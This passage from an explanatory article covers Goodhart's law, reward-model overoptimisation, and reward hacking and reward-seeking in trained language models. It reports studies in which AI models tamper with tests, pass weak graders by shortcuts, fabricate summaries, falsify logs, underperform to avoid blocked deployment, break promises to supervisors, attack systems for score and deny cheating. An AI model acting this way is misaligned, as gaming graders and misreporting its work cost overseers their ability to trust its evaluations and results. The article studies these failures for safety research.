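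Differences in agent software can also change which model scores highest. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how well model rankings agree across agent software, with results from 0.15 on the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. The 0.15 estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58.

Running every model in the same agent program removes one source of unfairness, but the program may suit some models better than others. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, tested four models in each of four agent programs and found that the best program depended on both the model and the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* therefore recommends testing each model in several programs and reporting how much the conclusions change.

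## What happens when an imperfect grader is optimised

Reused tests, weak transfer and dependence on interfaces can mislead a developer even if the grader makes no mistakes. Real graders do make mistakes, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those the grader scored too highly. Training can therefore widen the proxy gap between score and real value.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

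The economist Charles Goodhart noted in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, explains that optimisation magnifies small differences between a stated goal and the real one. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart.

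Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. Developers often train a reward model, a language model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and its scores contain some error. The highest-scoring of 100 answers is probably good, but error probably also raised its score, so the score usually overstates its quality.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs outside the range where the score tracked quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, the reward model may give longer answers higher scores. The policy then writes answers much longer than any in that data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred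 short ones.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. Unlike extremal Goodhart, this failure can occur even at ordinary lengths.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent manipulates the proxy itself. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents have since tampered with the tests meant to check their work.

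### Why a noisy score disappoints

The regressional case has a simple formula. Let V be the true value of an output, E the grader's error and U = V + E the score. Suppose V and E are independent, normally distributed and average zero. To find the expected value of an output with score u, subtract a fraction k of the score from the value, which leaves a remainder W = V − kU. Then choose k so that W and U are uncorrelated:

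Cov(W, U) = Var(V) − k(Var(V) + Var(E)) = 0

k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

W and U are jointly normal, so if they are uncorrelated they are also independent, and W averages zero whatever the score is. Since V = kU + W,

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

where E[ ] denotes an average. If value and error vary equally, an output that scores 3 has an expected value of 1.5. The same arithmetic explains why the top scorer among 100 checkpoints of varying ability had only about half the lead in true ability that it had on the test.

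The fraction k is always positive, so under these assumptions a higher score still means a higher expected value, though the gain is smaller than the score suggests. If true value falls as the score rises, at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

### Heavy-tailed errors

If a grader's errors are normally distributed, an error more than five standard deviations above average occurs about once in 3.5 million outputs. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often, because its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, most of the very highest scores come from very large errors.

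Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the average value of outputs scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises, if the error is independent of the value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error instead has a sufficiently light tail and value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected outputs grows without bound. Selection can even do harm, since *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that score and value can be negatively correlated among the top scores when errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the value's.

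Keeping the policy close to the starting model does not necessarily help. Suppose the starting model produces a worthless output once in a million attempts, and the grader mistakenly gives it a reward of 1,000. A policy that produces this output 1% of the time gains 10 points of average reward at a KL divergence of about 0.08. If an even rarer output, one in 10 billion, earns 100,000, producing it once in 10,000 attempts gains the same 10 points at a divergence of about 0.001. The average reward could be very high while almost every answer stayed the same. If the grader's errors are normally distributed, the same gain requires more divergence as the rewards get larger, because outputs with very large errors are so rare.

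Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, were heavy-tailed. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model overrated. Using the best result in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point, at a KL divergence of 13. These findings are reassuring about the two models, but the theorem that optimisation works when errors are light-tailed also assumes that error and value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice.

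### Gao's proxy and gold reward models

To measure how far a reward model can be optimised against before it becomes unreliable, researchers need to know the true reward, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained and validated smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the comparisons.

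They optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. They measured the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted these laws for the gold reward R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

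Here α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's faults reduce it. The laws are curves fitted to the data, not derived from a theory, and the second can't be right close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Take an illustrative case of reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero:

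α − β − β ln d = 0, so ln d = 3 and d ≈ 20

It returns to zero where α = β ln d, which gives ln d = 4 and d ≈ 55.

| Distance d | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.1 | −0.1 |

The proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so a developer who watched only that score would not see the peak. At d = 55 in this example, the model is slightly worse than it was before training.

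Small improvements in the proxy can matter a lot. Reducing β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 20 to 55 and more than doubles its height, from 5.0 to 10.9. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model got larger. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, because it was better to begin with, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and had similar gaps between proxy and gold reward.

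Gao and colleagues attributed the decline in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, since ordinary noise cannot make the true reward fall. If they are right, retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs should help. Under their law, four rounds of d = 5, each with a fresh reward model, would give a gold reward of 4 × 3.0 = 12 in the example above, compared with 5.0 for one round of d = 20. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. A KL penalty, by contrast, had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early.

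The gold reward also came from a model, so the experiments left out any difference between what that model scored highly and what people want. Human labellers introduce a similar error when they choose answers that only look good.

### Later work on reward models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data affects the result, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. According to their analysis, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

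√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. At first the gain grows with √K, as Gao and colleagues had found. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, the data become the limit, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

Taken literally, the formula means that increasing the data from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. It fitted far better than formulas in which the gain grows with M or √M, but for the smallest proxy, growth with ln M fitted equally well. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy, so the formula still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

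Aouad and colleagues write in their review that other researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues also write that combining several reward models reduces the damage.

### Equal rewards for solutions and shortcuts

In RLVR, a program replaces the reward model. If it returns only pass or fail, the reward has no heavy tail, because no grading error can give an output more than the reward for a pass. But a shortcut that passes gets the same reward as the intended solution, as in the GRPO example.

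When a grader passes both proper solutions and shortcuts, which becomes more common depends largely on how often the model produces each before training. Suppose a model solves a hard task properly in 2% of attempts and passes by a shortcut in 8%. If training increases both kinds of pass in proportion until the model always passes, 20% of attempts will be proper solutions and 80% will be shortcuts. The score will have risen by 90 percentage points, but the real success rate by only 18. On an easier task that starts with 60% proper solutions and 1% shortcuts, fewer than 2% of attempts would end up as shortcuts.

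The proportions may change in real training. The more common kind of pass gets reinforced more often, and a shortcut learned on hard tasks may spread to tasks the model used to solve properly. In that case the score can rise while real performance falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets out mathematically when this happens. It also shows that even the complete record of a training run doesn't help detect wrong answers that the grader accepted, because the record lists them as successes. Finding them requires an independent check of the answers.

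### Shortcuts in a logic task

Helff and colleagues measured such shortcuts in 1,000 logic problems. Each problem describes several trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the difference, such as "eastbound trains carry a red car". A weak grader checks only whether the answer labels the given trains correctly. A model can satisfy it by listing the eastbound trains, without finding any rule.

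To catch this, Helff and colleagues graded each answer a second time after renaming the trains and cars, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule about red cars. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed only the first check. The table shows results for some of the models. The hard group contains 250 problems, and effort is how much reasoning the developer's setting allows.

| Model | Hard problems solved with a real rule | Hard problems passed by a shortcut | Shortcuts on all 1,000 problems |
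|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 23.6% | 83 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 7.2% | 32 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 73.6% | 368 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 2.8% | 13 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0% | 0 |

With the weak grader, GPT-5 Nano would have scored about 77% on the hard problems, compared with 68% for GPT-5 Mini at high effort and 50% for GPT-5. The stricter check reverses this order. More than 90% of the shortcuts were on the harder half of the problems, which fits the arithmetic above, since proper solutions to these problems are rare.

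Helff and colleagues describe shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR, because the eight models they classed as trained without it produced none. However, two OLMo 3 models trained with RLVR also produced none, and the researchers had to presume which training method OpenAI used for its models. The comparison between OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 is cleaner, because the newer model had the same kind of training for longer. OLMo 3.1 used a shortcut on 13 problems, and its success rate on the easiest problems fell from 99% to 81%.

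The best evidence that a weak grader causes shortcuts comes from Helff and colleagues, who trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with a weak grader and the other with a stricter one. In the weak-grader run, the rewards from the two graders rose together until about step 250. After that, the weak grader's reward kept rising while the stricter grader's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The model's real ability stopped improving but did not collapse. In the stricter-grader run, the two rewards stayed together. There was only one run with each grader, and the task was unusual in having an easy and obvious shortcut.

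### Shortcuts outside the training tasks

A tendency to take shortcuts could also carry over to tasks unlike those in training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its user would not want. In one, the model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty and the automatic check covers only the format, so a model that makes up a summary passes. In another, a customer-service agent can improve its ratings by giving the feedback link mainly to friendly customers. Five of the eight settings involve no coding or command line.

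In all four pairs of open models compared, the model gamed tasks more often after reinforcement learning for reasoning than before it, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The average relative increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Much of the training also involved coding and mathematics, so gaming seems to have carried over most strongly to similar tasks.

Part of the increase may reflect greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some of the models made little progress on the more complicated tasks before reinforcement learning, so they could not have gamed those tasks. The OLMo pair, which had the smallest increase, also went through another kind of preference training between the two versions. Because the researchers did not have the training records, they couldn't tell whether the models had learned to exploit graders or had picked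 up a general style of reasoning that makes loopholes easier to notice.

Allowing more reasoning increased gaming in all six models tested this way, but the effect was small and differed between settings. Telling the models not to use the exploit reduced gaming in most of them without eliminating it. When the instructions for the article task let models skip a task they could not do, nearly all models made up a summary less than 3% of the time.

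### Disagreement about the cause

Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour reinforcement learning creates. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In the first, RLVR works well even when the grader accepts some wrong answers, and any cheating was already present in the model before RLVR. The evidence for this includes experiments in which up to 20% of the grader's verdicts were noise. In the second, RLVR amplifies even a trace of cheating from earlier training.

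The type of grading error probably explains some of the disagreement. When a grader accepts wrong answers at random, the mistakes largely average out because no strategy reliably earns the undeserved reward. But a model can learn to produce a particular flaw if the grader accepts every answer that has it.

Models also differ in how readily they learn to exploit a weak grader. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI reports that it built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and had more trouble than expected getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning. When it taught cheating directly through supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried the cheating over to other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

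### Rates of cheating in current models

In December 2026 several news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The reports all rely on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched that month. The tracker measures reward hacking as the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should respect (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

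The table gives some of Gray Swan's rates. The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
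| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates among the 20 models all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. A new model does not necessarily have a low rate. Gemini 4 Hydrogen is not among the seven, although the tracker lists it under 12 November 2026, close to the two GPT-6.2 models, listed under 17 November. Low rates had also appeared in an earlier test of 13 models, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, where rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1. The two tests use different tasks, so comparing their results does not show a trend.

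Other tests from 2026 found worse behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most would not admit to cheating when asked. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six leading models and told agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, before agents had seen any teammates' work, 33% cheated. That instruction comes close to inviting shortcuts, so the figure better reflects how often agents cheat when tempted than how often they cheat in ordinary work.

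Some of what these tests count as cheating may be a reasonable reading of unclear instructions. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra played chess in a test of "your ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts without saying so. When Hoang added a definition stating that the test was of the model's own reasoning, it did not use the program in any of five further attempts. The added definition doesn't explain why the model had not mentioned the program in the first 20.

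A low rate of shortcuts can also depend on whether the model is told it is in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

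## Models that learn to work out what the grader rewards

Listing the eastbound trains passes a weak grader in one kind of logic problem but doesn't help on other tasks. A model that could work out what each grader rewards would not depend on any single trick, so it could do well even on tests unlike its training, as long as it could tell what they rewarded.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3. The prompt asked for a random odd number but also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

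### Habits and reward-seeking

A model can earn reward through a fixed habit, without any information about the grader. The CoinRun agent always ran right, for example, and a coding model might learn to mark every difficult test as skipped. A reward-seeking model changes its behaviour depending on what it believes the grader rewards. Here, a model believes something if it answers and acts as though it were true.

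Reward-seeking is also different from reward hacking. A model can hack out of habit, and a reward-seeker may solve every task properly if that scores well.

Habits and reward-seeking lead to different results in a new environment. A habit of skipping tests stops working in a coding project that does not allow it, and a developer who evaluates the model there will notice. A reward-seeking model would look for whatever the new project's tests check and might still pass. Evaluation in held-out environments can therefore make a reward-seeking model look as though it had learned to do the task. The difference might appear only in deployment, where there may be no grader, or where the user wants something that no grader checks. The model could then try to satisfy a grader that does not exist, or fall back on what it learned from the rest of its training.

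According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis about trained models because it is a simple goal that requires no extra reasoning. A model with some other goal would first have to work out that pleasing the grader served that goal.

Varied training may favour reward-seeking over habits. A habit that works in only one of 100 equally common environments earns reward on 1% of tasks, while working out what the grader rewards could earn reward on all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to become dominant. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

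Patel suggested widening the range of environments as one remedy. If the toy model is right, this could replace many narrow habits with a single broad one. But ordinary competence also earns reward in every environment, so variety should strengthen it too. Experiments are needed to find out which grows faster in a real model.

### Reasoning about grading in o3

In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of how o3's written reasoning changed during training. It covered a stretch of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and came before any safety training. This stretch included no alignment environments, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

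On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, which used hard engineering tasks, so the model had not just started mentioning alignment tests everywhere.

OpenAI also tracked a broader category it calls metagaming, meaning any reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring that are not part of the task's scenario. For example, in an impossible programming task, the model considered whether hidden tests would detect its workaround for the requirements. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests.

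In a test called Log Falsification, where an agent is under pressure to falsify its records, metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the increase.

Incentives in the task affected how much the model reasoned about the evaluation. In another test, OpenAI told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training. It did not increase when OpenAI reversed the rule so that scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

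In many of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about as high as before, even though the model often reasoned about grading during those tests. In a task where it could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, the rate fluctuated but ended close to where it started. Successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments during this period, so it is unlikely to explain the increase in metagaming.

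OpenAI then compared the last checkpoint from this stretch with the deployed o3 model, which had also gone through alignment training. The table shows the percentage of attempts with metagaming in three tests.

| Test | Before alignment training | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| High scores block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

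Misaligned actions, such as deliberately scoring low, also rose from 1.7% to 10.8% of attempts in the test where high scores blocked deployment, but fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in Log Falsification. The model may have learned to keep honest records for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about grading. OpenAI had not yet found a way to distinguish between these explanations.

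Metagaming was much rarer in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding agent Codex, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These rates come from different models, so they are not comparable. They also include only metagaming that the models wrote down.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

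### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to why it acts as it does, so Højmark and colleagues looked for a test of behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes how Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether changing a model's beliefs about the grader changes what it does, as it should if the model is a reward-seeker.

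A capable model may think it is being tested if the prompt directly states the grader's preference. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, the model treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the way users preferred.

The researchers therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages that treat some claim as true. The documents described only what the grader and others preferred, and never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, because the trained model might simply have copied that behavior.

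An early version of the experiment changed a model's beliefs about one party at a time. This failed because models could infer one party's wishes from another's. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, was then trained on documents claiming that European Union law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that served its users could adopt the grader's preferred style because it assumed that users wanted it too.

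The final method gives the grader and another party, in this case users, opposing preferences. Python programmers can build a list with an explicit loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension, and the choice is usually a matter of taste. The researchers train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. The training set for each copy has about 4,600 documents about each party. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

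The grader gap is

gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

where R is the percentage of answers with comprehensions. As an invented example, a model with a fixed habit might use comprehensions 70% of the time in both copies, which gives a gap of zero. A reward-seeker might use them 90% of the time in the first copy and 10% in the second, for a gap of +80 points. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap.

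A rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move closer to that limit, so for most comparisons the researchers converted each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. A change from 50% to 59% is about 0.4 on this scale, and a change from 90% to 99% is about 2.4.

### The grader gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capability training, again before any safety training. They used three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The parties form six pairs, each with two directions, so covering all three style choices required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

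Across 14 programming tests, the average gap in favour of the grader was larger at the latest checkpoint than at the earliest, regardless of which other party the grader was set against. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clearest on short Python problems and a task involving a promise to a supervisor, but weaker and less certain on ordinary agentic programming and tasks that included a moral dilemma.

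The rise might have occurred because later checkpoints learned the documents better. The small changes between the other parties do not rule this out, because a model that gave equally little weight to users and European law would show a gap near zero however well it had learned their preferences. Højmark and colleagues separately examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately explained the rise.

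They also tested a choice that matters more than coding style. In the task with the supervisor, the model has to promise not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the job. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

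| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the log-odds scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before any document training, so documents about a grader that rewarded finishing the task had little effect. Documents about a grader that rewarded honesty had a large effect, even though they also claimed that the leadership wanted the task finished. After training on them, the model kept its promise much more often, apparently because it had learned from them that honesty would score well.

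At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest regardless of what the grader rewarded. In Log Falsification, the gap between the two sets was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

### Does the gap measure reward-seeking?

Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three copies of GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, each model's gap favoured the party it had been trained to please. On the other three tests, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users when the two conflicted. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the measurement, because the original GPT-OSS-120b already favoured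 the grader and the training to please users had been the least successful of the three.

A stronger check used two models that Redwood Research had trained separately to hack programming tasks. The table shows the average grader gap for comprehensions on short Python problems.

| Model | Original | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

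Redwood also noticed that GPT-OSS-120b took up reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly, which fits its larger increase. The documents never mentioned the hacks either model had learned, and coding style was unrelated to them. Training on hacks therefore seems to have made both models more sensitive to graders in general, at least in programming.

The upward trend in o3 comes from one training run of one model family, and o3 is now an old model. The tests were mostly short programming tasks. The researchers also compared only the parties they named, so some other influence, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models, could matter more than the grader. Fine-tuning on millions of words of invented text could change a model in unintended ways.

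In a small replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, whose developers publish checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no similar trend. This agrees with Helff and colleagues' finding that two OLMo 3 models trained with RLVR took no shortcuts in their logic task. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model is not a reward-seeker or that the recipe does not suit it.

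### Anthropic's 80 hackable environments

In an experiment it described in August 2026, Anthropic tested how large amounts of reward hacking would affect a much stronger model. It trained Hacker-Opus, a model of the same class as its Opus models, on 80 of its production environments that it knew were hackable. Anthropic intended Hacker-Opus as a plausible stand-in for what its normal training might produce without efforts to prevent and detect reward hacking.

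When a test had a clear grader, Hacker-Opus would take seriously harmful actions to get a high score, including unauthorised attacks on computer systems in simulations. The checkpoint it was trained from never made such attacks. Anthropic found that Hacker-Opus's written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score highly.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or where misbehaving would not raise the score. Anthropic found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the task at hand. It describes the model as seeking reward within the current episode, meaning a single attempt at a task.

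This is close to what the idea of reward-seeking predicts. However, Højmark and colleagues worry that a reward-seeker's behaviour could go wrong when there is no grader, because nothing then ties it to what the developers intended. Hacker-Opus seemed to behave well without a grader and behaved worst when one was in view. Its earlier training may have made it behave well wherever there was no score to pursue. The environments were chosen because they were hackable, so the experiment does not show how often normal training produces a model like this.

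### When reward hacking spreads and when it does not

An earlier Anthropic experiment had found much broader effects. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) also trained a model in Anthropic's programming environments, after teaching it about possible hacks through synthetic documents. Once the model had learned to hack, it misbehaved in many other ways, such as sabotaging work, cooperating with malicious users and pretending to be aligned. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It still occurred when they described the hacks in the prompt instead of using the documents.

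The UK's AI Security Institute then tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models, using competitive programming problems with three possible hacks. The models reliably learned to hack, but broader misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some training runs.

In another 2026 experiment, researchers told GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 nothing about hacks in advance and let them discover hacks through reinforcement learning alone. Both models also cheated more often on unfamiliar programming tasks, and GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. But on six of MacDiarmid and colleagues' tests for broader misalignment, both models scored near zero before and after training, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes interfered with a monitor both before and after.

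Partway through training, the researchers tried to provoke broader misalignment by adding a prompt that described reward hacking as evil and forbade it. They hoped that a model rewarded for disobeying would come to see itself as bad. Hacking became less common for a while and then returned, but the misalignment scores hardly changed.

GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 both developed emergent misalignment when the researchers instead used supervised fine-tuning on examples known to cause it. So the way a model learns to misbehave seems to matter as well as the model itself.

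Synthetic documents might explain some of the difference if they teach a model to associate hacks with a malicious character, although MacDiarmid and colleagues' version without documents is evidence against this. The variety of hacks might also matter, because a model that uses the same three hacks everywhere may come to treat cheating as part of its character, while one that needs dozens may learn them as separate techniques. The experiment with reinforcement learning alone may also have used too little training, or too many similar software tasks, for broader misalignment to develop. Some attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning reportedly failed and went unpublished, so the published results may make it look more common than it is.

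The idea about variety seems to contradict *Physics of RL*, in which more varied training makes a general strategy more likely. But a model can become a thorough reward-seeker without becoming malicious, and these experiments tested for both. Hacker-Opus, for example, showed severe reward-seeking but little sign of malice elsewhere. OpenAI found no sign that o3 took on a malicious character, although it reasoned more and more about grading.

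### Reflexes or a general motive

People who work with these models disagree about whether such behaviour comes from a collection of reflexes or from a motive to please graders. Those who favour reflexes point to habits that persist when they no longer serve a purpose. A user may tell a Claude Opus model that a behaviour is annoying, and the model will agree and then do it again. A model trying to win the user's approval, or even to fool a careless judge, would presumably stop. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept using hidden test rules after researchers had edited the tasks, which also looks like a reflex.

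The models in the experiment with reinforcement learning alone were also surprisingly passive in seeking reward. In a maze task, they could have searched the file system and found the code that calculated their reward, but they usually didn't look. The few times they did, they exploited the code. They often tried the first hack they came up with and then gave up.

Reflexes are a poor explanation for the grader gap. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in either 87% or 9% of attempts, depending on which invented documents about the grader it had trained on. A reflex acquired in earlier training would not reverse because the model had read these documents. Hacker-Opus also carried out long sequences of actions in unfamiliar simulations, which are hard to attribute to reflexes alone.

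The positions overlap. Critics of the general-motive view accept that models sometimes adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but expect this mainly in tasks that resemble training. Højmark and colleagues also describe reward-seeking as something a model does with certain kinds of input, not as a fixed property of the model. A chat model might try to satisfy the user in conversation but reason about graders when given a repository with failing tests.

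The kind of grader used in training may also matter. Unit tests are fairly easy to predict, so a model can get more reward by reasoning about them. If the grader is another language model with a long list of criteria, and the task starts halfway through a realistic piece of work, guessing the criteria may be harder than doing the job well. The same training run could then produce reward-seeking in some settings and ordinary helpfulness in others.

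Researchers still disagree about how much of deployment resembles training closely enough to bring out reward-seeking. So far they have measured the grader gap almost entirely on programming tasks, so measuring it on ordinary requests, such as planning a trip or editing a letter, would help.

### Measuring what training selects

Comparing checkpoints can show that a trait became more common, but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test explanations they have mostly argued about in words. The team reports that experiments with several reinforcement-learning set-ups and models confirmed the framework.

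A simple invented example, which is not taken from the framework, shows what a training pressure is. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a task and mentions the grader in 30 of them. Of those 30 attempts, 18 pass, compared with 35 of the other 70. The overall pass rate is 53%, and the standard deviation is 0.499. Under GRPO, the average advantage of attempts that mention the grader is

(0.60 − 0.53) / 0.499 = +0.14

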